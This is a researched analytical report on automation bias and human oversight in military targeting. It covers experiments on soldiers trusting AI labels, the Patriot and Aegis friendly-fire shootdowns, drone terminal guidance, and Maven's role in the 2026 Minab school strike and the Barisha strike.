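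The experiment was too small to rule out effects that would matter in a war. If we treat every decision as independent, the margin of error on the difference in mistake rates between right and wrong labels is about 8 percentage points for the clear clips and 12 for the blurred ones. Wrong labels could cause one extra mistake in every ten decisions, and this experiment might easily not have detected it.

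More worryingly, in one set of clips where the stranger wore military clothing and the screen showed a wrong label, the team's model gives a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision when he held a rifle and a 32 per cent chance when he held a camera. By that estimate, about two-thirds of trainees would shoot the man with the camera, and about 80 per cent would if the footage were blurred. The team chose an unusually shaped camera because soldiers do meet unfamiliar objects.

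Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the trainees as hesitant to shoot. They report that in the clear clips the trainees decided correctly 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire, and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have shot. That contradicts the camera result. The numbers do fit that result if they mean that 96.1 per cent of decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9 per cent of decisions to shoot were right. This reading implies that 48 per cent of the clips showed a weapon, close to the half expected from a balanced design, whereas the paper's reading implies 68 per cent.

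On the reading that fits, the trainees shot about 97 per cent of the armed people and 41 per cent of the harmless ones. With blurred footage, they shot about 92 per cent of the armed and 52 per cent of the harmless. Most of these false positives came from one odd camera, so the figures are not a reliable estimate of Australian gunners' error rate. But a person at the trigger is supposed to prevent false positives, and the trainees made many of them with or without the software. Correct labels on the screen did not measurably help the trainees.

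The trainees also overwhelmingly thought they had decided correctly, even when they hadn't, and they were more confident with blurred footage than with clear. They tended to call a label helpful if it matched their own judgment and unhelpful if it didn't, whether or not it was accurate.

Dobos and colleagues, reporting the same experiments, suggest that the trainees ignored the labels partly because the briefing had warned them the labels could be wrong. Many also said that they stopped trusting the AI after its first visible mistake. The labels were wrong half the time, so this was the right response, and it would be unfair to call it algorithm aversion. The same response would be harmful with a good system. If software is right 95 per cent of the time, about 46 per cent of new users will still see at least one mistake in its first 12 outputs. If they reacted like these trainees, they would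 give up on a tool that may well be more accurate than they are.

### Approving strikes on an AI's word

The largest military sample comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a Journal of Conflict Resolution article on two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close copy of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested its effect on combat decisions. According to the abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2026) reproduces in full in *AI for Military Support*, they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations to the system reduced this aversion.

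The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* lists Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross as leaders of an experimental survey of military personnel. Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same research, which he did with Shandler and Gross. He reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, and that more detailed information closed the gap. He found no automation bias, and cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

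This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. But officers can approve fewer strikes without getting any better at telling real targets from civilians. Suppose there are 1,000 proposed strikes, 900 on real targets and 100 on civilians. Officers approve 80 per cent when the proposals come from people and 70 per cent when they come from software. If they choose the extra rejections at random, strikes on real targets fall from 720 to 630 and wrongful strikes fall from 80 to 70. That spares ten groups of civilians, which is a real benefit, but one approved strike in ten is still wrong (70 of 700), the same as when the proposals came from people (80 of 800).

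A preference for human sources also doesn't prove algorithm aversion as defined here, which requires that the machine deserved more trust than it got. If the officers correctly believed that intelligence from human sources was slightly more reliable, they should have approved more strikes based on it.

Such a belief could also explain why the gap grew with expected civilian harm. Under the threshold rule discussed earlier, if a wrongful attack is as bad as k missed targets, an army should attack only when the chance of being right is above k/(k + 1). For example, an officer might think that a colleague's report is 95 per cent likely to be right and the same report from software 90 per cent. If k is 5, the threshold is about 83 per cent, and both reports pass. If more civilians are nearby and k rises to 15, the threshold is about 94 per cent, and only the colleague's report passes. These numbers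 are invented, but the example shows that caution at high stakes need not be irrational.

### What explanations do

The Israeli study measured how explanations affected officers' willingness to approve a strike, while the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Both results can hold, because an explanation can make an officer more willing to approve a strike without making the officer more likely to be right.

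The value of an explanation depends on whether the officer can check it. If software labels a man a militant because he often changes his phone number, an officer who knows that civilians in the area do the same has a good reason to reject the recommendation. If the explanation is only that the man matches a pattern of hostile behaviour, the officer can't check it but may still feel reassured. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to question the output and verify it independently. The review also found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

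The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* says that explanations also promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", which is encouraging. An experiment could show that explanations reduce error only if it attached them to both right and wrong recommendations. Good explanations should raise approval of the right ones and lower approval of the wrong ones. If approval of both goes up, the explanations are persuading operators without helping them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

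### Why the results differ

Although some recent experiments found soldiers sceptical of AI advice, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) found people too willing to follow it. Holbrook and colleagues asked people to tell enemies from civilians in a simulated drone-strike task, then showed them the opinion of an AI that disagreed at random. People reversed their first answer in most of the disagreements and became less accurate.

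The results probably differ partly because some participants could see more for themselves than others. The Australian trainees watched a person for up to 20 seconds and trusted what they saw. Holbrook's participants had to judge under much greater uncertainty, and most members of the public in the aircraft test were close to guessing. People with little evidence of their own have less reason to resist advice, good or bad. An officer reviewing a target on a screen may have live video of a launcher and be able to check the label, or may have only a name and a score and be unable to check anything without opening the intelligence behind them.

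Time matters for the same reason. Participants in the aircraft test had 7 or 10 seconds to give their first answer, whereas some of the Australian trainees complained that their clips were too slow to feel urgent. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspect that people would use the labels more under pressure.

The studies also compare different things. Mosier compared pilots who had an automated aid with pilots who didn't, the Israeli study compared an AI's information with a human officer's, and the West Point study compared cadets with civilians. Officers could prefer a human source to an AI and still follow both too often. The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1 per cent of rounds) as for an AI (6.5 per cent), which suggests that some of what looks like automation bias is deference to advice, whatever its source.

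The experiments also differ from real use in how often the machine was wrong, which was half the time in the aircraft and Australian tests. Researchers do this to collect plenty of mistakes from a short session, but it also teaches participants to be suspicious. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An accurate targeting system could therefore lead to more misplaced trust than any of these experiments found. But it would also make fewer errors for people to miss, so the final error rate could still fall.

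Testing this directly would take a long session or many participants. With software that is right 97 per cent of the time, 74 per cent of participants would see no mistakes in ten rounds. Even with many participants, sessions of 12 or 20 minutes like these can't reproduce the effect of accepting a thousand good recommendations in a row over several months. They also can't test the fear of "moral deskilling" that Dobos and colleagues describe, in which soldiers who leave hard decisions to software gradually lose the ability to make them.

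This recent work does not measure omission errors either. In the aircraft test, participants who received no advice could not revise their answer, so the researchers could not tell whether people became less watchful when the machine gave no advice. Yet an operator may most need to keep looking when the software fails to report a launcher.

Finally, survey participants decide alone and their answers kill nobody, whereas an officer in a target centre has a commander who wants more targets and rules that set how much checking is enough. This difference may explain why Israeli personnel were so wary of AI in an experiment, while one Israeli officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, whose lists the army had already approved. *What is Human in Judgment?* makes a similar distinction. If commanders write procedures that tell soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy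 warrants, the commanders cause the resulting errors, and training operators to be sceptical will not remove them.

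## Supervising weapons that act in seconds

In those experiments, nothing happened until the participant answered, but an air-defence weapon may fire unless somebody stops it, and its target may be travelling several miles a minute. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares two such American systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. In semi-automatic mode, the software picks out threats and a person orders each launch. In automatic mode, the software fires at anything that meets set conditions, and a person can only stop it.

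### Four jobs in one minute

A supervisor has to notice that something needs attention, diagnose whether the software is right, decide what to do, and act while it still matters. The only time available for diagnosis is what the other three steps leave.

A Patriot crew in 2003 had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of a British inquiry. In a hypothetical split of that minute, the crew might need 5 seconds to notice a new symbol on the screen, 5 to decide, and 5 to fire or hold back, leaving 45 seconds for diagnosis. An electronic query to the aircraft might take 10 seconds, and a radio call to headquarters, relayed through another unit, might take 40, so the crew couldn't do both. If the engagement lasted only 25 seconds, they would have time only for the electronic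 query.

### Watching a system that is nearly always right

A crew may also start late because their attention has wandered. Kahn and colleagues write that people affected by automation bias watch both the system and the task less carefully. They give the example of Tesla's then president, who tested Autopilot in the weeks before the first fatal US crash involving the system in 2016 and admitted that he had driven past exits because he was busy with emails and calls.

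Suppose an air-defence battery tracks 200 aircraft a day and its software misclassifies one in 10,000. The software then makes a mistake about once every 50 days. An operator who double-checks every track may go seven weeks without finding one, and will probably conclude that skipping the check does no harm. Operators can also lose skill. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 raised concern that automation had left pilots with too little practice for the complicated situations in which they have to take over.

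Kahn and colleagues give no measurements of attention in air-defence crews, and the best-known accidents don't look like lapses of attention. In the three shootdowns described below, the crews noticed the aircraft but misidentified them.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, and the interceptor killed both men in the Tornado.

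The crew sent the Tornado an identification friend or foe (IFF) query before firing, but this repeated a check that the software had already made. The software recognised hostile missiles partly by their flight path and partly by the lack of a reply to an IFF query. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that didn't show in the cockpit, so asking again could only confirm the mistake, as with the two reviewers who shared an out-of-date database.

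The RAF board of inquiry listed several earlier decisions that contributed. The Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture. The people who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had also not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

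Training made the crew less likely to catch the error. They had been taught to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. According to the Ministry of Defence, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But a real missile could destroy the radar and kill the crew while they wait. Tighter classification criteria might have prevented this false alarm without using any of the minute the crew had to decide.

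The engagement may have lasted longer than that minute. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes. That figure includes the interceptor's flight, but the flight is unlikely to account for all of the difference.

US officials gave a simpler explanation. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, attributes the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment and says the crew followed existing procedures. A working IFF reply would have prevented the launch, but equipment fails in every war, and the other seven factors on the British list helped make this failure fatal.

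### The Navy jet

Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last email home, had named American Patriots as one of his main worries.

Much less information is public about this case. According to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, US Central Command found that a Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the air-defence headquarters, which then wrongly designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that two batteries made the same mistake and that soldiers broke launch procedures, but the official summary does not explain why they misidentified the jet.

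Riggs (2004) asked in *Blue On Blue*, a local television investigation, whether chronic faults in the newly upgraded Patriot had contributed. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), quoting that investigation, describes crews seeing false targets that the system labelled as incoming ballistic missiles. Such faults are a plausible cause, but Central Command's summary neither confirms them nor rules them out.

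The case complicates the RAF board's view that better links to headquarters would have helped an isolated crew in the Tornado incident, because this time headquarters was in contact and agreed with the mistake. It is unclear from the published summary whether headquarters had any information of its own.

Patriots also destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the war, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Two of the 11 objects that these reports describe Patriots hitting, or 18 per cent, were therefore friendly aircraft. UPI reported more than 1,000 aircraft over Iraq every day, which would make over 20,000 flights in three weeks and an error rate of about one in 10,000 flights. The true rate was higher because many of those flights never came near a Patriot, but the gap between the two rates shows the same base-rate problem as with Lavender's list.

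### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with about 290 people on board. In this case, the data from the ship's Aegis system were correct. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the system's recordings with what the crew had reported.

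The airliner had left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew had received warnings of a possible attack that weekend.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Aegis data | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | IFF code in the mode civil aircraft use | Labelled the aircraft an unknown, assumed enemy |
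| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, same code | Reported a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | Told the task force commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 feet | The captain held fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, reported that it was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet | Launched two missiles |

The F-14 report probably came from a badly designed control. An operator selected the airliner on his console, but the console's IFF receiver stayed set to the area around Bandar Abbas until he moved it by hand, which he did not do for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so he may well have picked up a signal from a military aircraft parked on the airfield. From then on, the air-defence team was convinced that it was tracking a fighter. One officer jumped up and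 told the captain it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him.

The reports of descent are harder to explain, because the sailor who made them had a display showing the aircraft climbing. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress unconsciously fits the evidence to what they expect. The investigating officer also thought the sailor might have confused altitude with range, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. The senior air-warfare officer passed the reports to the captain without looking at his own display, and told the investigators that he "had no reason to doubt them".

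The captain first heard of the aircraft about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He gained roughly another minute and a half by holding fire at 20 miles, but the crew grew more certain of the wrong conclusion during that time. The consoles showed a climbing aircraft throughout, and checking the altitude would have taken seconds. The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude.

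Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still closing on the ship and had not answered radio warnings.

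Crowe had a point, since correct data do not guarantee a correct identification. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that identifying the type of aircraft still required human judgment. Aegis supplied the altitude and the IFF code, and a military aircraft could have sent the same code.

The best evidence that people could have judged the aircraft correctly comes from the USS Sides, another American ship about 18 miles to the east. Its captain saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. He considered its course relative to his ship, the absence of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and precedent. Two of his crew recalled concluding that it was an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims and telling their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing this. The captain's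 decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and his ship was not in the gun battle.

### Did doctrine make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues present the two systems as opposites. The Army favoured the machine and its crews accepted wrong classifications, while the Navy favoured human decisions and its crew misread good data.

The evidence about the Army is fairly strong. Official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles leave so little time. Critics said the training stressed "rote drills" over judgment. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software did not suit the mission. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. That fits the British finding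 that crews had learned to trust the system, and suggests that a human approval step does little if training discourages people from using their judgment.

The evidence about the Navy is weaker. Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown. It warns sailors that IFF equipment may malfunction, but tells them to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and they can't get the correct reply. A Patriot crew following that rule would have fired at the Tornado. So the two services' instructions may have differed less under time pressure than their general philosophies suggest.

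The air-warfare officer on the Vincennes believed his shipmates and didn't look at the Aegis screen. The crew's mistake came from misplaced trust in people, not distrust of computers, so more scepticism about machines would not have prevented it.

The inquiries suggest that both the Army and the Navy gave crews too little practice at telling harmless aircraft from threats. The RAF board found that Patriot training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Fogarty recommended that the Navy hold missile exercises in which some of the incoming drones fly like airliners, close to simulated enemies. Crews who practise mainly on hostile targets get little experience of holding fire, though nearly everything they track in war may be harmless.

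Even with better evidence, these cases could not show which service's approach is more accurate. Patriot's main job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, while the Vincennes was operating among more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. The incidents were 15 years apart, and we know about them because they ended badly. A fair comparison would need the number of aircraft each service tracked, the false alarms its crews caught and the real threats they missed. One more accident can also easily change how the services compare. On 22 December 2024, a month after the CSET brief appeared, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in what Central Command called an apparent case of friendly fire. Both pilots ejected safely, Fabey reported for Janes in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

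### Letting software steer

Taking control away from a person seems to reduce error in one part of the task, steering the weapon into its target. Ukrainian pilots fly small explosive drones into targets by watching video from an onboard camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes why they usually miss. Signals can lag by two to three seconds, during which a vehicle at 80 kilometres an hour travels about 45 to 67 metres. Russian jammers placed around valuable equipment can also cut the radio link in the last 200 to 300 metres, when the pilot needs it most.

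With terminal guidance, a computer on the drone flies it for those last seconds. The pilot finds a target on the video, confirms it and flips a switch. The software locks on to the target and flies the rest of the way without needing the radio link. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) lists terminal guidance among the specific, predictable tasks that are easier to build into drones because they need little computing power.

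According to CSIS, this kind of navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. CSIS also says strikes are three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits only if the manual rate is near 20 per cent. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so they have less to gain. The report draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, and it doesn't describe a trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without the navigation. It also counts landing within a "reasonable radius" as success, which may not be close enough to destroy a tank. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but a real gain is easy to believe because an onboard computer can keep steering when the link fails.

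Terminal guidance corrects steering errors, such as missing the tank that the pilot chose. It doesn't correct identification errors, such as mistaking a tractor for a tank. If pilots send 100 drones, 90 at military targets and 10 at civilian vehicles they have misidentified, terminal guidance can help steer all 100 but won't correct the 10 misidentifications.

| Hit rate | Military targets hit | Civilian vehicles hit | Share of hits that are wrong |
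|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (manual) | 13.5 | 1.5 | 10% |
| 75% (guided) | 67.5 | 7.5 | 10% |

With better steering, the same 100 drones hit five times as many civilian vehicles. If the army instead stopped once it had hit 13.5 military targets, it would need only 20 guided drones and would hit 1.5 civilian vehicles, as before.

Locking on early can also remove a last chance to correct a mistake. A pilot who is still steering can turn away if a child runs into view, provided the link works. CSIS says that after locking on with VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, a pilot who still has a link can make only small adjustments.

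Automatic target recognition, in which software also finds the target, is harder to judge. CSIS writes that such software can spot decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but also that they confound both algorithms and human operators. The Ukrainian drone maker quoted earlier blamed camouflage for the many targets that automatic targeting misses at the front. The 70 to 80 per cent success rate is for terminal guidance, in which the operator confirms the target before the software takes over, so it provides very little evidence of how well software would choose a target.

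## Maven in use: the Minab school strike and the record in Somalia

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian officials put the toll at more than 175 children and teachers, according to the Reuters story *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In March, the Iranian government's count ranged from 168 to 180, and nobody outside the government had confirmed it, according to an Iranian-American journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly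 strike on Iranian school*.

The missiles hit where planners had aimed them. Jeffrey Lewis, a satellite imagery specialist at Middlebury College, told NPR that the images showed "very precise targeting" of almost every building in the compound (Michigan Public, 2026). The planners had misidentified the school, so more accurate missile guidance would not have prevented the strike on it.

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not released it by 21 September. More than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified version in July, and a Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was still under way. CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.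 Most accounts of decisions inside the military therefore come from anonymous officials. The physical evidence is easier to check. Anyone can buy satellite images, and weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

### An old entry in the target database

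The site once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying an Associated Press analysis, reports that the Iranians fenced the site off from the base and converted it into a school more than a decade ago. Commercial satellite images show separate walls and entrances, apparently complete by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website. The US military's target database still listed the site as a Guard facility in 2026.

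The school's location made the mistake easier to make. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise-missile base. But a planner who knew a school was there could still have attacked other buildings and not the school.

One American analyst noticed the changes and in 2019 recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a June report on the strike, says that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering updates by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for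 Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

At this point a person had found the error, but the connection between two systems failed. An automatic link that held any target with an unanswered note would have caught it. A rule requiring the analyst to get a reply from whoever maintained the entry might have caught it too, without new software.

According to The Decoder, staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both MIDB and MARS, did not directly address the flaws when Bloomberg asked about them, and pointed to its analysts' thorough work. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers created the target's coordinates from outdated data that the agency had supplied.

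The New York Times also reported, according to The Free Press Journal, that targeting staff relied on satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. The age of the images doesn't fully explain the mistake, because an image from 2019 should have shown the walls present in 2017 and the pitch visible in 2018. The images may have been older than reported or too poor to show these details, or somebody may have missed them. A new, sharp image would have solved the first two problems but not necessarily the third.

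An internet search might have been enough to find the school. The Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that Reuters found it just by scanning Iranian business listings. Such a search doesn't depend on the military's own records.

### Checks that commanders could skip

Officials partly blamed haste for the failure. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff once spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in the investigation.

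But Albergotti's sources thought the Minab target had probably come from a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's general counsel's office, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as responding to an attack without time to plan.

If comparing an old image of a site with a new one takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. Haste may explain why nobody did this in the last days of February, but the military had at least eight years to do it after the walls went up.

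Target vetting is optional under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it before strikes on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether the review included vetting.

Central Command either skipped vetting because a commander chose to, or vetted the site and missed the error, perhaps because its vetters relied on the same old entry as everyone else. According to The Free Press Journal, investigators found that the personnel involved were highly confident that the site was a Guard facility.

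Image-comparison software might have spotted the change at Minab, but it is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison. Albergotti's sources said that people normally review targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd to this software, which can detect small changes. This order seems wrong, because the software that can find a new wall runs only after a person has noticed a problem. It would make more sense to run the software on every target first and have people examine the sites that had changed.

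Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and Project Maven's founding director, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Commands are more likely to skip an optional check if few people are trained to do it.

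No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site either. These specialists help commanders check that targets are military, draw up no-strike lists that include schools, and report whether many civilians are nearby, according to another NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026). The Pentagon formalised the programme in 2022 with 200 staff, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and the cuts described earlier left fewer than 20. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and it regained only a handful of positions for the war.

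The cuts were only part of the reason. The officials told Bloomberg that there was also a decision not to involve the specialists in planning and operations, even though their reviews had become routine in recent years. The reviews were never mandatory, so the strike could go ahead without one.

Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards" in The Intercept (2026). Bryant was forced out of the programme, so he has a reason to defend it, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg weren't sure that a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts about Minab. Such a review does seem more likely to have raised doubts than another check of the target file, because civilian-harm specialists start by asking which civilians are at a site, and they need maps and local information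 to answer that. Even the old team of ten would have had about 100 targets each to review, so they would have needed to start well before the war.

### Expecting Maven to notice

The site entered Maven with its old classification and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The Los Angeles Times report does not make clear how much of that recommendation came from the software and how much from staff using it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

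Maven could have ranked targets perfectly and still recommended the school, which was wrongly labelled as a Guard naval facility. The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list, so better ranking software would have made the wrong label more dangerous by moving the school towards the top.

The officials' main criticism was that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials said it wasn't clear why they expected this. If this is right, those personnel made an omission error, because they treated the lack of an alert as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

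Relying on software for a check it doesn't do can be worse than having no software. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 target records are out of date. Staff who know that nobody else will check compare images of every site and catch five of the outdated records. If they think the software is checking, they wait for alerts that never come and miss all ten, even though the software has made no errors of its own.

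Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

Palantir's reply is fair about the wrong label, since nobody has suggested that Maven created it. The reply is less convincing on over-reliance, because people who design a targeting screen can influence what users assume about it. For example, they could show the date of the latest image beside each target, or a warning that nobody has checked the entry since 2019, and neither would need AI. The military could also have trained its staff in what Maven did not check.

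After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target and for mistakes that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This supports the idea that software can help with stale records, but it comes from one unnamed source, who did not say how many bad records the functions had found or missed, or how many false alarms they had raised.

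Some targeting experts have suggested a similar check against public services such as Google Maps. If it flagged 8 of the 10 out-of-date records in the example and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the 990 good ones, staff could spend their time on the 58 or so sites most likely to be wrong instead of examining all 1,000. But the check would miss two out-of-date records, and staff would have more reason to trust any target it hadn't flagged.

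### Were people or AI to blame?

In March, Albergotti reported that people, not AI, were to blame for the strike. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign. They said that the analysts who compile target lists had failed to recognise changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or not added it to the database. Albergotti thought AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can process far more information than people.

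Albergotti's account and the September reports of over-reliance on AI can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Albergotti was explaining how the wrong entry got into the database, while the officials in September were also explaining why nobody caught it before the attack.

The incorrect database record was a more basic cause of the strike than over-reliance on Maven. According to the military experts Albergotti interviewed, the school would have come off the target list if somebody had corrected the database. Without Maven, Central Command's planners would still have had a school labelled as a Guard facility, and that label had already survived several human reviews. Planners working more slowly might have noticed the error or might not have reached the site on the first day, but they could easily have attacked it anyway. If the officials are right, over-reliance on Maven removed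 a chance to correct the record.

Each account also goes beyond its evidence. Albergotti concluded that the speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong" 18 days after the strike, when the Pentagon's formal investigation had barely begun. His suggestion that AI would have avoided the error is plausible for software that compares images or searches the internet, but the AI that Central Command was using handled the site and, as far as anyone has reported, did not flag a problem. The September officials do not say how many people relied on Maven or which checks those people skipped because of it. Officials may also prefer an explanation that puts some of the blame on a contractor's product.

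In September, a UN fact-finding mission came to the harsher conclusion that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and wrote that this "went beyond negligence". The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times. Its report is not binding, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council as having "accomplished nothing for human rights". An attacker must verify targets whether people or software drew up the list, so the legal finding doesn't depend on how the blame is divided between them.

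### The vehicle at Barisha

At Minab, Maven passed on a human mistake. In an earlier strike, its recognition software seems to have made a correct identification, and people then attacked civilians.

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that most American surveillance was trained on the compound, and that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle. The study's account draws on Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven and earlier NPR reporting.

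A man named Barakat later told NPR that he was on his way home from work at an olive press with two friends, who had stopped to buy coffee. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review it opened after NPR investigated.

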